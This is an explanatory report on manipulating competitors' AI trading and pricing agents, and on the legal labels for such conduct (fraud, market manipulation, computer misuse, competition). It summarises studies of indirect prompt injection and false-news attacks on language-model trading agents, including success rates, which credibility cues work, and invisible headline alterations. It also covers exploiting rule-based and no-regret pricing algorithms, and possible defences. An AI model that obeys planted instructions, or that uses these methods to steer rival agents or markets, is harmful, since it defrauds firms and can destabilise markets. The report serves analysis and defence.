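# Manipulating a rival firm's AI trading or pricing agent: how it is done and how the law classifies it

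## What trading and pricing agents read, and the legal labels at issue

A trading agent is software that decides on and places orders in a financial market on its own, using fixed rules, a trained model or a large language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that takes in and produces text). A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's selling prices for goods or services, often in response to rivals' prices. Both use material from outside the firm, such as market quotes, news, social media posts and competitors' web pages. A competitor produces some of this material and can shape it to change what the software does. Some ways of doing this are old commercial tactics, while others come close to hacking. The law classifies them under categories that legislators and judges developed mostly with human victims in mind.

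### From input to order

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The bid is the highest price anyone in the book offers to pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. If the bid for a share is $10.00 and the ask is $10.02, a trader who wants the share at once pays $10.02. A market maker is a trader that continuously quotes prices for both buying and selling, and it earns the two-cent difference when it buys at the bid and sells at the ask. It loses money when the price moves against it just after a trade, so market-making software monitors the book for signs of a move. One such sign is a surge of new buy orders, and the software commonly responds by raising both quotes.

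Software of that kind works mostly on numbers and very fast. An agent built on a language model is usually slower and takes in more kinds of material. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, give its general form. On each trading day the agent receives a market snapshot (opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the volume traded, and technical indicators) along with text from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts' commentary. They write the agent as a function:

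π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is the snapshot and x is the text. The output is an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two prices, tp and sl, at which the agent will later close the position to take a profit or cap a loss. The function doesn't check where x came from. The agent that Wang and Saxena built for their tests is 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They argue that a retail trader would realistically run an agent like this, because larger designs can take minutes to make each decision, and by then the news has lost its value.

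*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger design that imitates the staff of a trading firm. Analyst agents each cover one kind of input, such as news or social media. Two researcher agents argue for and against buying, trader agents with different risk tolerances propose a trade, and a risk manager agent makes the final decision, again a single daily choice to buy, sell or hold. Someone who posts on Reddit or publishes an article online can feed information to the analyst agents without accessing the firm's own systems. The later agents work from the analysts' conclusions, so a false post may reach them only as a line in an analyst agent's report.

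A pricing agent reads the firm's costs, stock and recent sales rather than an order book. It also reads the prices that rivals show on their websites or on a shared marketplace, and it returns a price that the firm then offers to everyone. A rival's price is legally important because it is both data for the agent and a real offer to customers. The rival can therefore change the agent's input by changing its own price, without anyone saying anything false.

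### What can mislead each kind of agent

A rule-based agent compares numbers with thresholds that a person set. For example, *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American retail broker Robinhood, includes a sample instruction to buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. An invented news story has no direct effect on such a rule, but a 2% fall triggers it whatever the cause. Anyone who knows the rule and can push the price down that far knows which order will follow.

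Pricing rules have the same weakness. Suppose a shop's software keeps an item 1% below the cheapest rival's price, the item costs the shop $15, and that rival charges $20. The software charges $19.80, and the shop earns $4.80 on each sale. If the rival drops to $17, the software drops to $16.83 and the shop earns only $1.83. If the rival has only a few of the item in stock, it gives up little by cutting its price. The shop can limit the damage by setting a floor price, but above the floor the rival can still control what the shop charges.

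Developers build a trained agent by fitting a model to past data, or by letting it try actions and rewarding the profitable ones (reinforcement learning). The resulting behaviour is stored in a large set of numerical weights, not in a rule that someone wrote. In live use, a staged pattern in the quotes may mislead the agent by resembling one that used to come before a price rise. During training, a rival's staged behaviour can become part of what the model learns. A pricing agent that keeps learning while it sets prices faces both problems at once. An outsider has to infer the agent's rule from its behaviour, and the agent's owner may not know the rule much better.

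Prompt injection is possible because a language-model agent receives its owner's instructions as text, in the same form as everything else it reads. A prompt injection is text that the model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to instruct it. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material the agent fetches, such as a web page or a social media post. Competitors seldom have direct access to each other's agents, so indirect injection is the main concern between them. Na and colleagues reproduced indirect injection by appending directives to otherwise legitimate social media posts.

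Information injection is the use of false or misleading content, without any instructions, that an agent takes as evidence. The method is older than language models. In April 2013 a hacking group, the Syrian Electronic Army, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136 billion of market value within three minutes. Now the reader may be a program that has authority to trade and no colleague to consult. Wang and Saxena stress that an injected instruction has to override the agent's task, whereas a false report of a chief executive's arrest is the kind of information the task tells the agent to act on. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect such a report. It is less clear whether false news is also more effective than injected instructions.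 Wang and Saxena had far more success with false news, but Na and colleagues, using a different set-up, found no significant difference.

Presentation also affects language-model pricing agents, though it would not affect a fixed rule, and changing only the presentation is hard to call lying. Wang and Saxena cite earlier work in which these agents changed their prices when experimenters altered the formatting of numbers, the order in which competitors appeared or the accompanying commentary, without changing the values.

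Products on sale blur these distinctions. On the page where it suggests the 2% rule, Robinhood also suggests having the agent use news, social sentiment and recent quotes to build a case for and against a stock. Two customers with the same software can therefore have quite different vulnerabilities, depending on what they asked the agent to do. Even when a customer asks for the fixed rule, a language model carries it out, and Robinhood warns that such agents can misinterpret instructions.

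### Who uses these agents now

Banks, funds and market makers have traded with rule-based and trained software for decades, and airlines, hotels and online shops have long let software adjust their prices. In 2026 retail brokers began to let customers have a language model operate their accounts. The model usually connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for calling outside tools. The broker supplies tools for tasks such as checking a balance or placing an order, and the customer chooses the model that uses them.

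The American broker Public (2026) announced its own agents on 31 March. The customer describes a task in plain language, and the agent carries it out when the conditions are met. According to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, the agent does only what the customer tells it to, which would make it a rule-based system that takes instructions in plain language. Public also has a separate link for outside models, through which it says Anthropic's Claude can place real trades in stocks, exchange-traded funds, options and cryptocurrency.

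Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May as a beta, for shares only. The agent trades in a separate account that the customer funds. It can see the customer's other Robinhood accounts but cannot trade in them, and it can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked for that. Robinhood (2026) reported in *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by 29 September, though some of these accounts may be idle. The company announced a built-in version the same day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that it will be available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

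Interactive Brokers (2026) started more cautiously on 1 June, letting Claude prepare orders but requiring the client to approve every trade. In October the firm announced Autonomous Trading, a service in which it says a connected model monitors markets and submits orders without approval for each one. According to the product page, *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the agent can trade only in a partition funded with cash from the main account, and it cannot sell short, borrow or trade penny stocks. To qualify, a client must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks while approving each order. Excluding penny stocks probably also makes manipulation harder, because outsiders can often move the price of small, thinly traded shares with little money. The firm says it plans to offer the service to eligible clients of its American, Australian, Singaporean and British companies.

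Some other brokers have done the same. The review site StockBrokers.com, in *Best Brokers for AI Trading Agents in 2026*, found seven brokers with their own working link between outside agents and live accounts. It found that Charles Schwab and E*TRADE had only connections built by outside developers, and that Fidelity had no public interface that an AI tool could use.

All these customers are individuals, since Interactive Brokers excludes organisational accounts from autonomous trading and Robinhood's agentic account is an individual account. The 150,000 accounts therefore don't show how many firms let a language model trade for them. Na and colleagues describe multi-agent trading systems as moving from research prototypes to live deployments that control real assets, but they give no count. The retail products are better evidence of how easily anyone can now assemble such an agent and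 of what it reads when it runs.

The comparison site Finder reviewed the public disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and reports in *What happens to your money* that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. A customer whose agent trades on false information that someone planted can probably recover little from the broker, and any remedy would be against whoever planted it.

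### Four cases

Suppose that Firm A wants to steer the agent of a competitor, Firm B. Four stylised cases cover the main ways of doing it.

To use *planted text*, A hides an instruction on its own public web page where a human visitor would not notice it. B's agent fetches the page during its normal work, treats the instruction as if it came from B, and acts on it.

In the *false feed* method, A puts a false report or quote into a source that B's agent relies on, such as a news feed, forum or data service. The agent then does what B built it to do, but using false information.

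A *bait order* is an order or trade that A makes mainly to trigger a predictable reaction from B's trading agent and profit from it. A may be willing to trade at the prices it names. If A instead bids or offers with the intent to cancel before execution, the tactic is spoofing.

In a *price lure*, firm A posts prices chosen to move firm B's pricing agent, and B ends up charging too little or too much. A's offers are real, and any customer who accepts one gets the goods at the posted price.

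Spoofing belongs in the same inquiry as false reports because the order book is a market-making agent's main source of information. A bid that A means to withdraw distorts that agent's next quote about as directly as a false headline distorts the decision of an agent that trades on news. Wang and Saxena leave spoofing out of their study because they see it as targeting the mechanics of the exchange and not the agent's reasoning. That distinction is sensible for an agent that reads the news once a day, but it fits a market-making agent badly.

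The cases differ in how much falsehood they involve. The false feed contains a plain lie. A spoofed order arguably implies a false claim that A is willing to trade, but a bait order that A will honour does not. The price lure contains no falsehood. Planted text is harder to classify this way because an instruction is neither true nor false; what is wrong with it, if anything, is that A has no right to instruct B's software. The cases also differ in ownership. A's web page and prices are its own to change, while the false feed often runs through someone else's channel.

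### Four labels

Market manipulation is, broadly, conduct that gives other traders a false picture of the supply, demand or price of something traded on a financial market. Fraud is using a material misrepresentation to get money or property. A misrepresentation is a false statement, express or implied, and it is material if it could influence the recipient's decision. Computer misuse means entering or damaging a computer, or taking or altering its data, without authority. The main US federal statute against it is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Ordinary competition means trying to win business from rivals by price, quality or speed, which the law generally permits even when a rival loses heavily.

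The legal label determines who can sue or prosecute and what they must prove. A securities regulator can pursue someone who rigs a share price but has no authority over the price of detergent, so the price lure is mostly outside its jurisdiction. A defendant charged with fraud can answer that nobody lied and that a machine cannot be deceived. Under a computer misuse statute, permission matters more than truth, so a hidden instruction might be covered even though it asserts nothing, while an outright lie on a public forum might not be. If the conduct is classed as competition, B has no claim against A, but it can change its own software.

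## Steering a trading agent with planted instructions and false news

Planted instructions and the false feed both reach Firm B's agent as text mixed in with everything else it reads. Wang and Saxena call planted instructions an attack on the control plane (the orders the agent follows) and false reports an attack on the data plane (the evidence it weighs). They argue that a trading agent will usually resist planted instructions but act on false evidence. Their tests on one small agent support this, but tests on a larger system do not.

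### Why an agent might refuse an order and believe a lie

A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a web-browsing agent keeps both in a single running record, and that either can influence its next action.

Any resistance therefore has to come from the model's training or from the owner's prompt. A trading prompt provides some resistance. In theirs, Wang and Saxena instruct the model to follow price trends, hold one position at a time and answer in a fixed format. A planted order to forget these instructions conflicts with a specific goal, and the model mostly keeps to that goal. But nothing in the prompt conflicts with acting on a false report, because reacting to news is part of the agent's task.

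This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Saxena inferred it from success rates and did not examine the model's internal workings. It also depends on a strict prompt. A planted instruction conflicts less with a looser task, such as "research this company".

### Tests on one small agent

Wang and Saxena ran the 130-line agent on 15 large and mid-sized American stocks. For each stock, they recorded the agent's decision on ordinary input, then added one piece of hostile text to the news and ran the agent ten times for each text. The attack success rate is the fraction of runs in which the action or the number of shares changed at all. To rule out random variation, they reran the clean input 150 times, and the decision never changed. Including the follow-up tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions.

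Planted instructions changed the agent's decision in 13.8% of 3,000 runs, and false or slanted information changed it in 61.7% of 3,750 runs. The most effective kind of false or slanted information was a single invented fact, which changed the decision in 79% of runs. A fake panel of technical indicators did so in 65%, and vague claims about market mood were least effective at 51%. The most effective planted instructions, which claimed authority over the agent, changed the decision in only 23% of runs.

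The comparison between the two groups is imperfect in two ways, though neither comes close to explaining the gap. A quarter of the instructions tried to misuse tools this agent did not have, and excluding them raises the average to 16.2%. One type of slanted information also told the agent to decide on the supplied evidence alone, so it was partly an instruction.

False reports also tended to push the agent in a chosen direction. In a separate test of 990 runs, Wang and Saxena used false reports that imitated real kinds of market-moving event, such as takeovers and regulatory decisions. The agent changed its decision 543 times, and in 474 of those (87%) it took the action the false report favoured. With vague talk about sentiment, the match rate fell to 52%, which they regard as close to chance.

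Two of the invented facts, both about executive misconduct, changed the decision on every stock in every run. Wang and Saxena then varied the wording of such reports while keeping the claim the same. When they removed either the named source or the urgent language from one report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility and does not check the claim. But the drop comes from one report on one stock, with five repetitions per version. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of language-model forecasters in which false articles had the same effect regardless of the claimed publisher. How much these cues matter probably varies between systems.

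The agent did check whether the news concerned the right company. When Wang and Saxena left a report about one company in another company's feed, the report changed only 7% of decisions.

The attack's success depended more on what the agent was about to do than on most features of the text. A fake indicator panel succeeded in 91% of runs where the agent would otherwise have held back, but in only 12% where it was about to buy. When the agent was about to buy, it already had real indicators that justified buying, and the fake ones rarely changed its decision. The success rate fell to zero once the agent owned the stock, but this is an artifact of the measurement, because the agent had already decided to sell in those tests and a false report could hardly change its answer.

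The owner's settings had a similar effect. On five stocks, a conservative trading mode cut the average success rate from 70% to 28%. The rate fell to zero on the three stocks where the agent would have done nothing, and stayed at 70% on the two where it planned to buy.

### Larger and newer models

Better models than GPT-4o-mini, which is old and cheap, can also be manipulated, though less often. Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest texts on five stocks. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 44% and GPT-5, a reasoning model, in 45%.

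The two stronger models failed in different ways. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators completely, apparently because they contradicted the real ones in its input, but it accepted the invented facts 93% of the time. GPT-5 accepted the invented facts less often (43%) and the fake indicators more often (60%). The figures each come from a handful of texts and three repetitions, so they hardly support a ranking of the two models, but they do show that using a more capable model is not enough to prevent manipulation.

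One model's response to false reports depended heavily on whether they were labelled. By default, Wang and Saxena placed the added text under a label that marked it as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ignored all of the labelled false reports. When the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines, they changed its decision 46% of the time. The other three models in this test, two from OpenAI and one from Google, changed theirs in 60% to 72% of runs without the label. Wang and Saxena don't report repeating the planted-instruction test without the label. Since real attackers don't label their work, the paper's 13.8% may underestimate what a rival could achieve.

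Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three more recent models: gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. All three sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same when given the fake press release that cost Emulex, an American technology company, $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. At least two of the three are fast, low-cost versions, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

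Better evidence on planted instructions comes from online shopping rather than trading. *Who Pays the Price?* introduces StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks on shopping agents. Wang and colleagues let the attacker write only where a real reviewer or seller could, in product reviews, ratings and product details. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. Across two agent systems, each running on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, planted instructions succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs. Attacks that targeted the shopper worked about half the time and mostly left the requested task intact, so the shopper might notice nothing wrong.

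These rates are several times higher than the 13.8% for the small trading agent. A shopping agent has many tools and a loosely worded task, and both give a planted instruction more ways to influence what the agent does. A trading firm's research agent that browses competitors' websites is more like the shopping agent than like a trading agent with a strict prompt, so the StakeBench figures may be the better guide when B's agent fetches a web page where A has planted text.

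### A team of agents with a tenth of its sources corrupted

Na and colleagues tested their simulated trading firm on Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin over 61 trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 daily decisions. They chose a period after the models' training data ended so that the models could not have learned these prices in training.

The false-news attack replaced one in ten of the articles that the news analyst agent received with an invented story. The planted-instruction attack added hidden directives to one in ten of the posts that the social media analyst agent received. An attack counted as a success only when it changed that day's final decision to the one the attacker wanted.

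False news succeeded on 21.8% of days when the aim was to make the system sell and on 19.1% when the aim was to make it buy. Planted instructions succeeded on 29.8% and 24.0% of days, respectively. The difference between the methods is not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.052 for selling and 0.25 for buying). Na and colleagues also repeated some tests three times, and the results for attacks on individual roles typically varied by about seven percentage points between runs. The study therefore doesn't show that planted instructions work better than false news, but it does contradict the idea that trading agents are generally unaffected by planted instructions.

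| | Wang and Saxena | Na and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One call to GPT-4o-mini | Several roles, with GPT-4.1 making the decision |
| What counts as success | Any change in action or number of shares | A change to the action the attacker wanted |
| Amount of hostile text | One added item | 10% of articles or posts |
| False information | 61.7% | 19.1% to 21.8% |
| Planted instructions | 13.8% | 24.0% to 29.8% |

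The stricter definition of success explains only a small part of the gap in the false-information row. If Wang and Saxena had counted only changes in the intended direction in their 990-run test, the rate would have been 48% instead of 55%. Na and colleagues also leave out days on which the system would have made the attacker's choice anyway, which raises their rates.

The amount of hostile text also makes little difference to whether an attack succeeds. Wang and Saxena placed an invented fact among as many as 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision. Those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. In tests that tried to make the agent buy, Na and colleagues raised the share of false articles from 10% to 80%, but the success rate rose only from 19% to 31%. With planted instructions, the rate went from 24% to 19% and then to 27%.

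The design of the agent probably matters most. Wang and Saxena tested false and slanted information on a single agent and on three kinds of agent team, using eight stocks. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. The rate was 28%, close to what Na and colleagues found, in a chain where a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which reported to a trader. It was 9% when three analysts with different specialities reported to an aggregator, which combined their views for the trader. When three analysts debated for two rounds instead, the rate was 74%, because the debate made the false story look like a consensus.

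A team can therefore weaken the effect of false news, but this doesn't explain why planted instructions worked better in the study by Na and colleagues than in the other one. Several differences could have contributed, though nobody has varied them one at a time. Na and colleagues aimed their instructions at an analyst whose task was to interpret posts, and it could follow them by weighing the evidence in a particular way without abandoning that task. This may conflict less with the agent's goal than an order to drop a trading strategy. Their false articles kept the sentiment scores of the real articles they replaced, so a story about a disaster could have a mildly positive score. The two attacks also reached different analysts through different sources.

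Results differ widely even among single agents. Wang and Saxena cite AutoRedTrader, which uses the target agent's responses to improve its misinformation and reached 26.67% on bitcoin data. The evidence suggests that false news works better than planted instructions against a single agent with a strict trading prompt, but there is no good basis for ranking the two methods in general.

### Attacks that need more access

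An outsider can carry out all the attacks above by posting in public. Other attacks require control over something between the public source and the agent's decision.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in two ways that human readers could not see. The first replaced letters in a company's name with near-identical characters from another alphabet, so that the software failed to connect the story with the stock. The second added an invisible clause that reversed the headline's sentiment. The first misled FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text, 99% of the time, and the second 67%.

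The attacker must either write the headline, as a dishonest editor or company could, or tamper with it on its way to the trading firm. A rival that publishes its own press releases can write headlines for news about itself. The method combines features of the planted text and false feed cases, because the added clause is invisible to people, like planted text, but contains a false statement about a company instead of an instruction.

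Agents that trade on numbers have the same weakness. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), which predates agents built on language models, describes small changes to a stream of market data that let an attacker control a trading bot's actions in real time. One pattern of changes worked on data and prediction models that the attacker had not seen. The attacker must be able to alter the data stream, which is much harder than posting on a forum.

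In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) test attacks that require still deeper access. They disturb a trading agent's market information, strategy, record of what it owns and order placement one at a time, and compare the resulting decisions and portfolio value with those from an undisturbed run. Na and colleagues also tested attacks from inside the system. When they tampered with the input to the risk manager agent, which makes the final decision, they got the result they wanted on more than 95% of days. A rival would normally have to break into B's systems to do the same, which would make the case much closer to ordinary hacking.

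### Changed decisions and lost money

Changing a trading agent's decision may not cost its owner any money. Na and colleagues simulated a $100,000 portfolio and measured how its final value changed when an attack altered one day's decision. Planted instructions lowered the value by an average of $30 per attempt, while false news raised it by an average of $4. The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions but lowered the value by only $43 on average. A typical successful attack had no effect on the value, because an order to buy does nothing when the portfolio is already fully invested.

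Longer campaigns did more damage. Without an attack, a version of the system in which the analysts voted earned 12.3 percentage points more than buying and holding the assets. False news throughout the quarter reduced that lead to 0.3 points. The lead of a version with one central decision-maker fell from 5.4 points to 1.4.

Wang and Saxena found that the victim of a sustained campaign can profit from it. The attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. Over two months, false information that pushed their agent to buy left it with $1,309 more on average than the same agent without the attack, from a starting balance of $10,000. Most of that gain came from one stock that happened to rise. False reports that pushed the agent to sell cost it $309 on average.

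Rizvani and colleagues report larger losses from altering headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation. This reduced annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, although the average loss was about 3%. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have suspected an attack.

The order itself is often useful to a rival. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each report that favoured buying caused the agent to commit $16,000 to $17,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Firm A could profit by buying before B's agent did and selling to it at a higher price, but that takes capital and a fast connection to the market. If B sues, it may find the changed orders easier to prove than a loss.

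A false public report also reaches far more agents than B's. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena put 400 agents in a simulated market and had them react to a fake headline as the three recent models had. The market crashed in every run because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that American exchanges impose when a large stock's price moves too far. A firm would have trouble misleading only its competitor this way, and a general crash would attract investigators. Text on A's own website is easier to confine to agents that visit the site.

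### Defences

Filters that search for commands may catch a planted instruction but not a false report. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably catch false reports by examining the text alone. A true report and a false one can have identical wording, so a filter that checks only the wording must treat them alike. If it blocks more fakes, it also blocks more of the genuine news that the owner deployed the agent to use. Invisible text is easier to filter, since software can discard anything that a browser would not display.

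Using several analyst agents and an aggregator has the best measured result of any defence against false news, cutting the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. The false story still appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, but the aggregator added doubts and other evidence before it reached the trader agent. Wang and Saxena also checked that the group of agents wasn't merely trading less often than the single agent.

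Na and colleagues are less optimistic about teams of agents. When three analyst agents running on GPT-4.1-mini voted, false news almost never made the system sell (0.7% of days), but it made the system buy on 44% of days. On many of those days, one uncorrupted analyst was already voting to buy, so a single corrupted vote completed the majority. With two corrupted analysts, the share of days on which false news made the system buy rose to 69%. Results with Qwen, a Chinese family of models, showed no clear pattern. Voting helps when the uncorrupted agents agree with each other, but the owner can't count on that.

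Wang and Saxena propose defences that check something besides the text. An agent would act on a claim about a company only if the company had signed or filed it, or if independent sources confirmed it. Either rule would delay the agent or make it miss genuine early news, and firms use such agents largely for their speed. Wang and Saxena also suggest limiting how far a single unverified report can change the portfolio, which they expect firms to adopt sooner because it requires less new infrastructure. They tested none of these proposals. They recommend that future tests report how often a defence blocks real news as well as how often it stops an attack, since a filter that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

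Simulation gives some support for limits on the agent's orders. In the 400-agent market, an automatic halt and a hard loss limit, both operating outside the language model, each prevented the crash. Published designs rarely include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, seven of which came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit outside the model. The code also couldn't place real orders, so a firm using it would have to build that part and could add limits there. None of the 15 designs both traces where a news item came from and checks it against other sources. The separate accounts that Robinhood and Interactive Brokers require for outside agents already cap what a customer can lose, but they don't stop the bad trade.

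### What has happened outside the laboratory

The closest real precedent is the 2013 hack of the Associated Press's Twitter account, which shows that one short message from a trusted source can move an entire market within minutes. It is weaker evidence about automated trading, because Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part in the market's fall. They also think another drop of that size would require a message to reach many agents at once, when trading was thin and people had no chance to intervene. The attacker in their experiments can post only from its own account, not a news agency's.

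Na and colleagues cite a real loss from March 2025, when someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, send away 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. The attacker reportedly had unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard, so this was direct prompt injection rather than text planted in a public source.

None of these studies reports a firm steering a competitor's trading agent with planted text or false news. The trading experiments all used simulated money, mostly with a few large American stocks and one decision per day. Large stocks attract a lot of news, so a false report about a small company might face less contradictory coverage. A professional firm may also have human supervision and private data that the test agents lacked. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology and say the answers support their assumptions about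 how such systems handle news. The survey makes an attack on a working firm plausible, but nobody has published a test of one.

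## Steering a rival's pricing algorithm

Firm A can change the data Firm B's pricing agent reads by changing its own price. The results A can achieve depend on whether B's agent follows a fixed rule, learns from experience or passes the data to a language model.

### Exploiting a fixed rule

Suppose B's software charges $1 less than the cheapest rival but never less than $60. A normally charges $100 for the same product, so B charges $99. A then lists a single unit at $61. B's software drops to $60, and A buys all 50 of B's units for $3,000. B is now out of stock, and A resells the units at $100 each for $5,000, a gross gain of $2,000.

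If each unit cost B $50, B still makes a profit of $500, but it would have made $2,450 by selling the same units at $99. B's owner chose the $60 floor, but probably meant it as the lowest acceptable price for an occasional sale rather than for the whole stock.

Several things can go wrong for A. A customer may buy the lure before B's software reacts, which costs A $39 compared with its normal price and removes B's reason to stay at $60. Other shoppers may buy B's stock first. A also needs 50 customers willing to pay $100 and must cover fees and shipping. A 15% marketplace commission on the resales would cut A's gain to $1,250, or to nothing if B's floor were $85.

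B can raise its minimum price, limit how many units one customer may buy, or have the software ignore sellers with very little stock. It can also require a person to approve any large price cut. Firms usually buy such software to match genuine price cuts, and these measures make B slower or less willing to do so.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon.

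### Field evidence that sellers pull rivals' prices up

An undercutting rule also follows a rival's price upwards. If A goes back from $61 to $100 and B still has stock, B's software returns to $99. Some repricing tools use this by undercutting the cheapest competitor until they reach the seller's minimum price, then jumping back to a preset maximum. If the competitors' software follows the jump, everyone's price rises and the undercutting resumes from a higher level. Prices then move in cycles, with long runs of small cuts between large increases.

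In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff measures the effect among sellers on Amazon. At first, sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. But when a seller in a market with fewer than six serious competitors adopted a strategy that regularly resets the price upwards, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

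Cycles were still fairly rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Musolff's model suggests that cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same, and that the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price.

This is good evidence that one seller's pricing strategy can move a competitor's price in a real market, but not that sellers use staged prices to buy out a competitor's stock. The competitor may benefit from a reset, because it can charge more and still be the cheaper shop. Resetting resembles algorithmic collusion in that both firms can benefit, whereas manipulation harms one of them. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices for consumers without collusion. The US Federal Trade Commission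 has accused Amazon of using a system called Project Nessie to exploit rivals' tendency to follow its prices.

### Shaping what a learning algorithm learns

Some pricing software learns from the profits that different prices have brought, and A can exploit it by giving it misleading experience.

Suppose ten customers a day buy from whichever of two shops, A and B, is cheaper, and each unit costs either shop $60. A can charge $120 or $99, and B can charge $100 or $80. Each evening, B's software adds up what each of its two prices would have earned since the start, and the next day it charges the price with the higher total.

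For 50 days A charges $120 and sells nothing. B charges $100 and earns $400 a day, whereas $80 would have earned $200. By the end of day 50 the running totals are $20,000 for $100 and $10,000 for $80. On day 51 A drops to $99. B now sells nothing at $100, but its software keeps that price until the total for $80 catches up, which takes another 50 days. A earns $390 a day over those 50 days, or $19,500. If A had charged $99 from the start, B's software would have settled on $80 and A would have sold almost nothing.

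B's software has performed well by the usual standard. Programmers judge such algorithms by their regret, which is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. B earned $20,000 in 100 days, the same as it would have earned by always charging $80, so its regret is zero. But it missed the $10,000 it could have made by switching to $80 on day 51.

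Researchers first worked out this kind of manipulation for auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a buyer whose software learns how to bid. The seller gives items away in early rounds and overcharges for them later. The software keeps overpaying because the bids that won free items still have the best record. With the right timing, the seller can collect nearly everything the items are worth to the buyer, without knowing what the buyer would pay in any given round. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that does the same to several buyers at once.

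*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to two-player games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V, which is the most A could earn per round if it announced its strategy in advance and B then chose its best reply. In the pricing example, V is $195 a day. A would announce a price of $120 on a random half of the days, which makes $100 just as good for B as $80, and A would earn $390 a day on the other half. A's staged prices earn the same average without an announcement.

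Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, A can earn as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner. V is at least what A would earn in a Nash equilibrium, where each firm's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and often more. In the example, A earns nothing in equilibrium.

A can sometimes do even better when B's algorithm is mean-based, which means that it almost always picks the option with the best running total. Deng and colleagues prove that in some games A can earn at least

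V′T − o(T), with V′ > V

over T rounds. The term o(T) grows more slowly than T, so it hardly affects the average in a long game, and A's advantage over V grows with every round. This requires B's software to have at least three options, which is why A could not beat V in the example. Many standard learning methods are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3. The same strategy works against all of them, so A doesn't need to know which one B uses.

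### Which learning algorithms resist

An algorithm resists this extra exploitation if it also has no swap regret. Swap regret is a stricter test that looks at each option separately, such as whether another price would have earned more on the days when the software charged $100. Ordinary regret compares only the totals for the whole period, so good results at one price can hide repeated mistakes at another. Deng and colleagues prove that A's long-run average against a no-swap-regret learner cannot exceed V. Programmers can use a known method to turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into such a learner. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without this property, an opponent can earn far more than V in at least one game.

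No swap regret offers only limited protection, because A can still earn V. With only two options, any no-regret learner also has no swap regret, so an algorithm that meets this stricter condition can charge $100 and sell nothing for 50 days. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that A's earnings may fall to V very slowly, and that games with private information, or with several moves in each round, require stronger conditions.

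Resistance to manipulation also depends on the market. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a proof that in repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, opponents cannot manipulate algorithms that adjust their bids in small steps towards higher profit. This holds even though these algorithms don't generally have the no-swap-regret property. In price competition, however, they cite results showing that even a simple, unchanging strategy against a no-regret learner can lead to prices above the competitive level.

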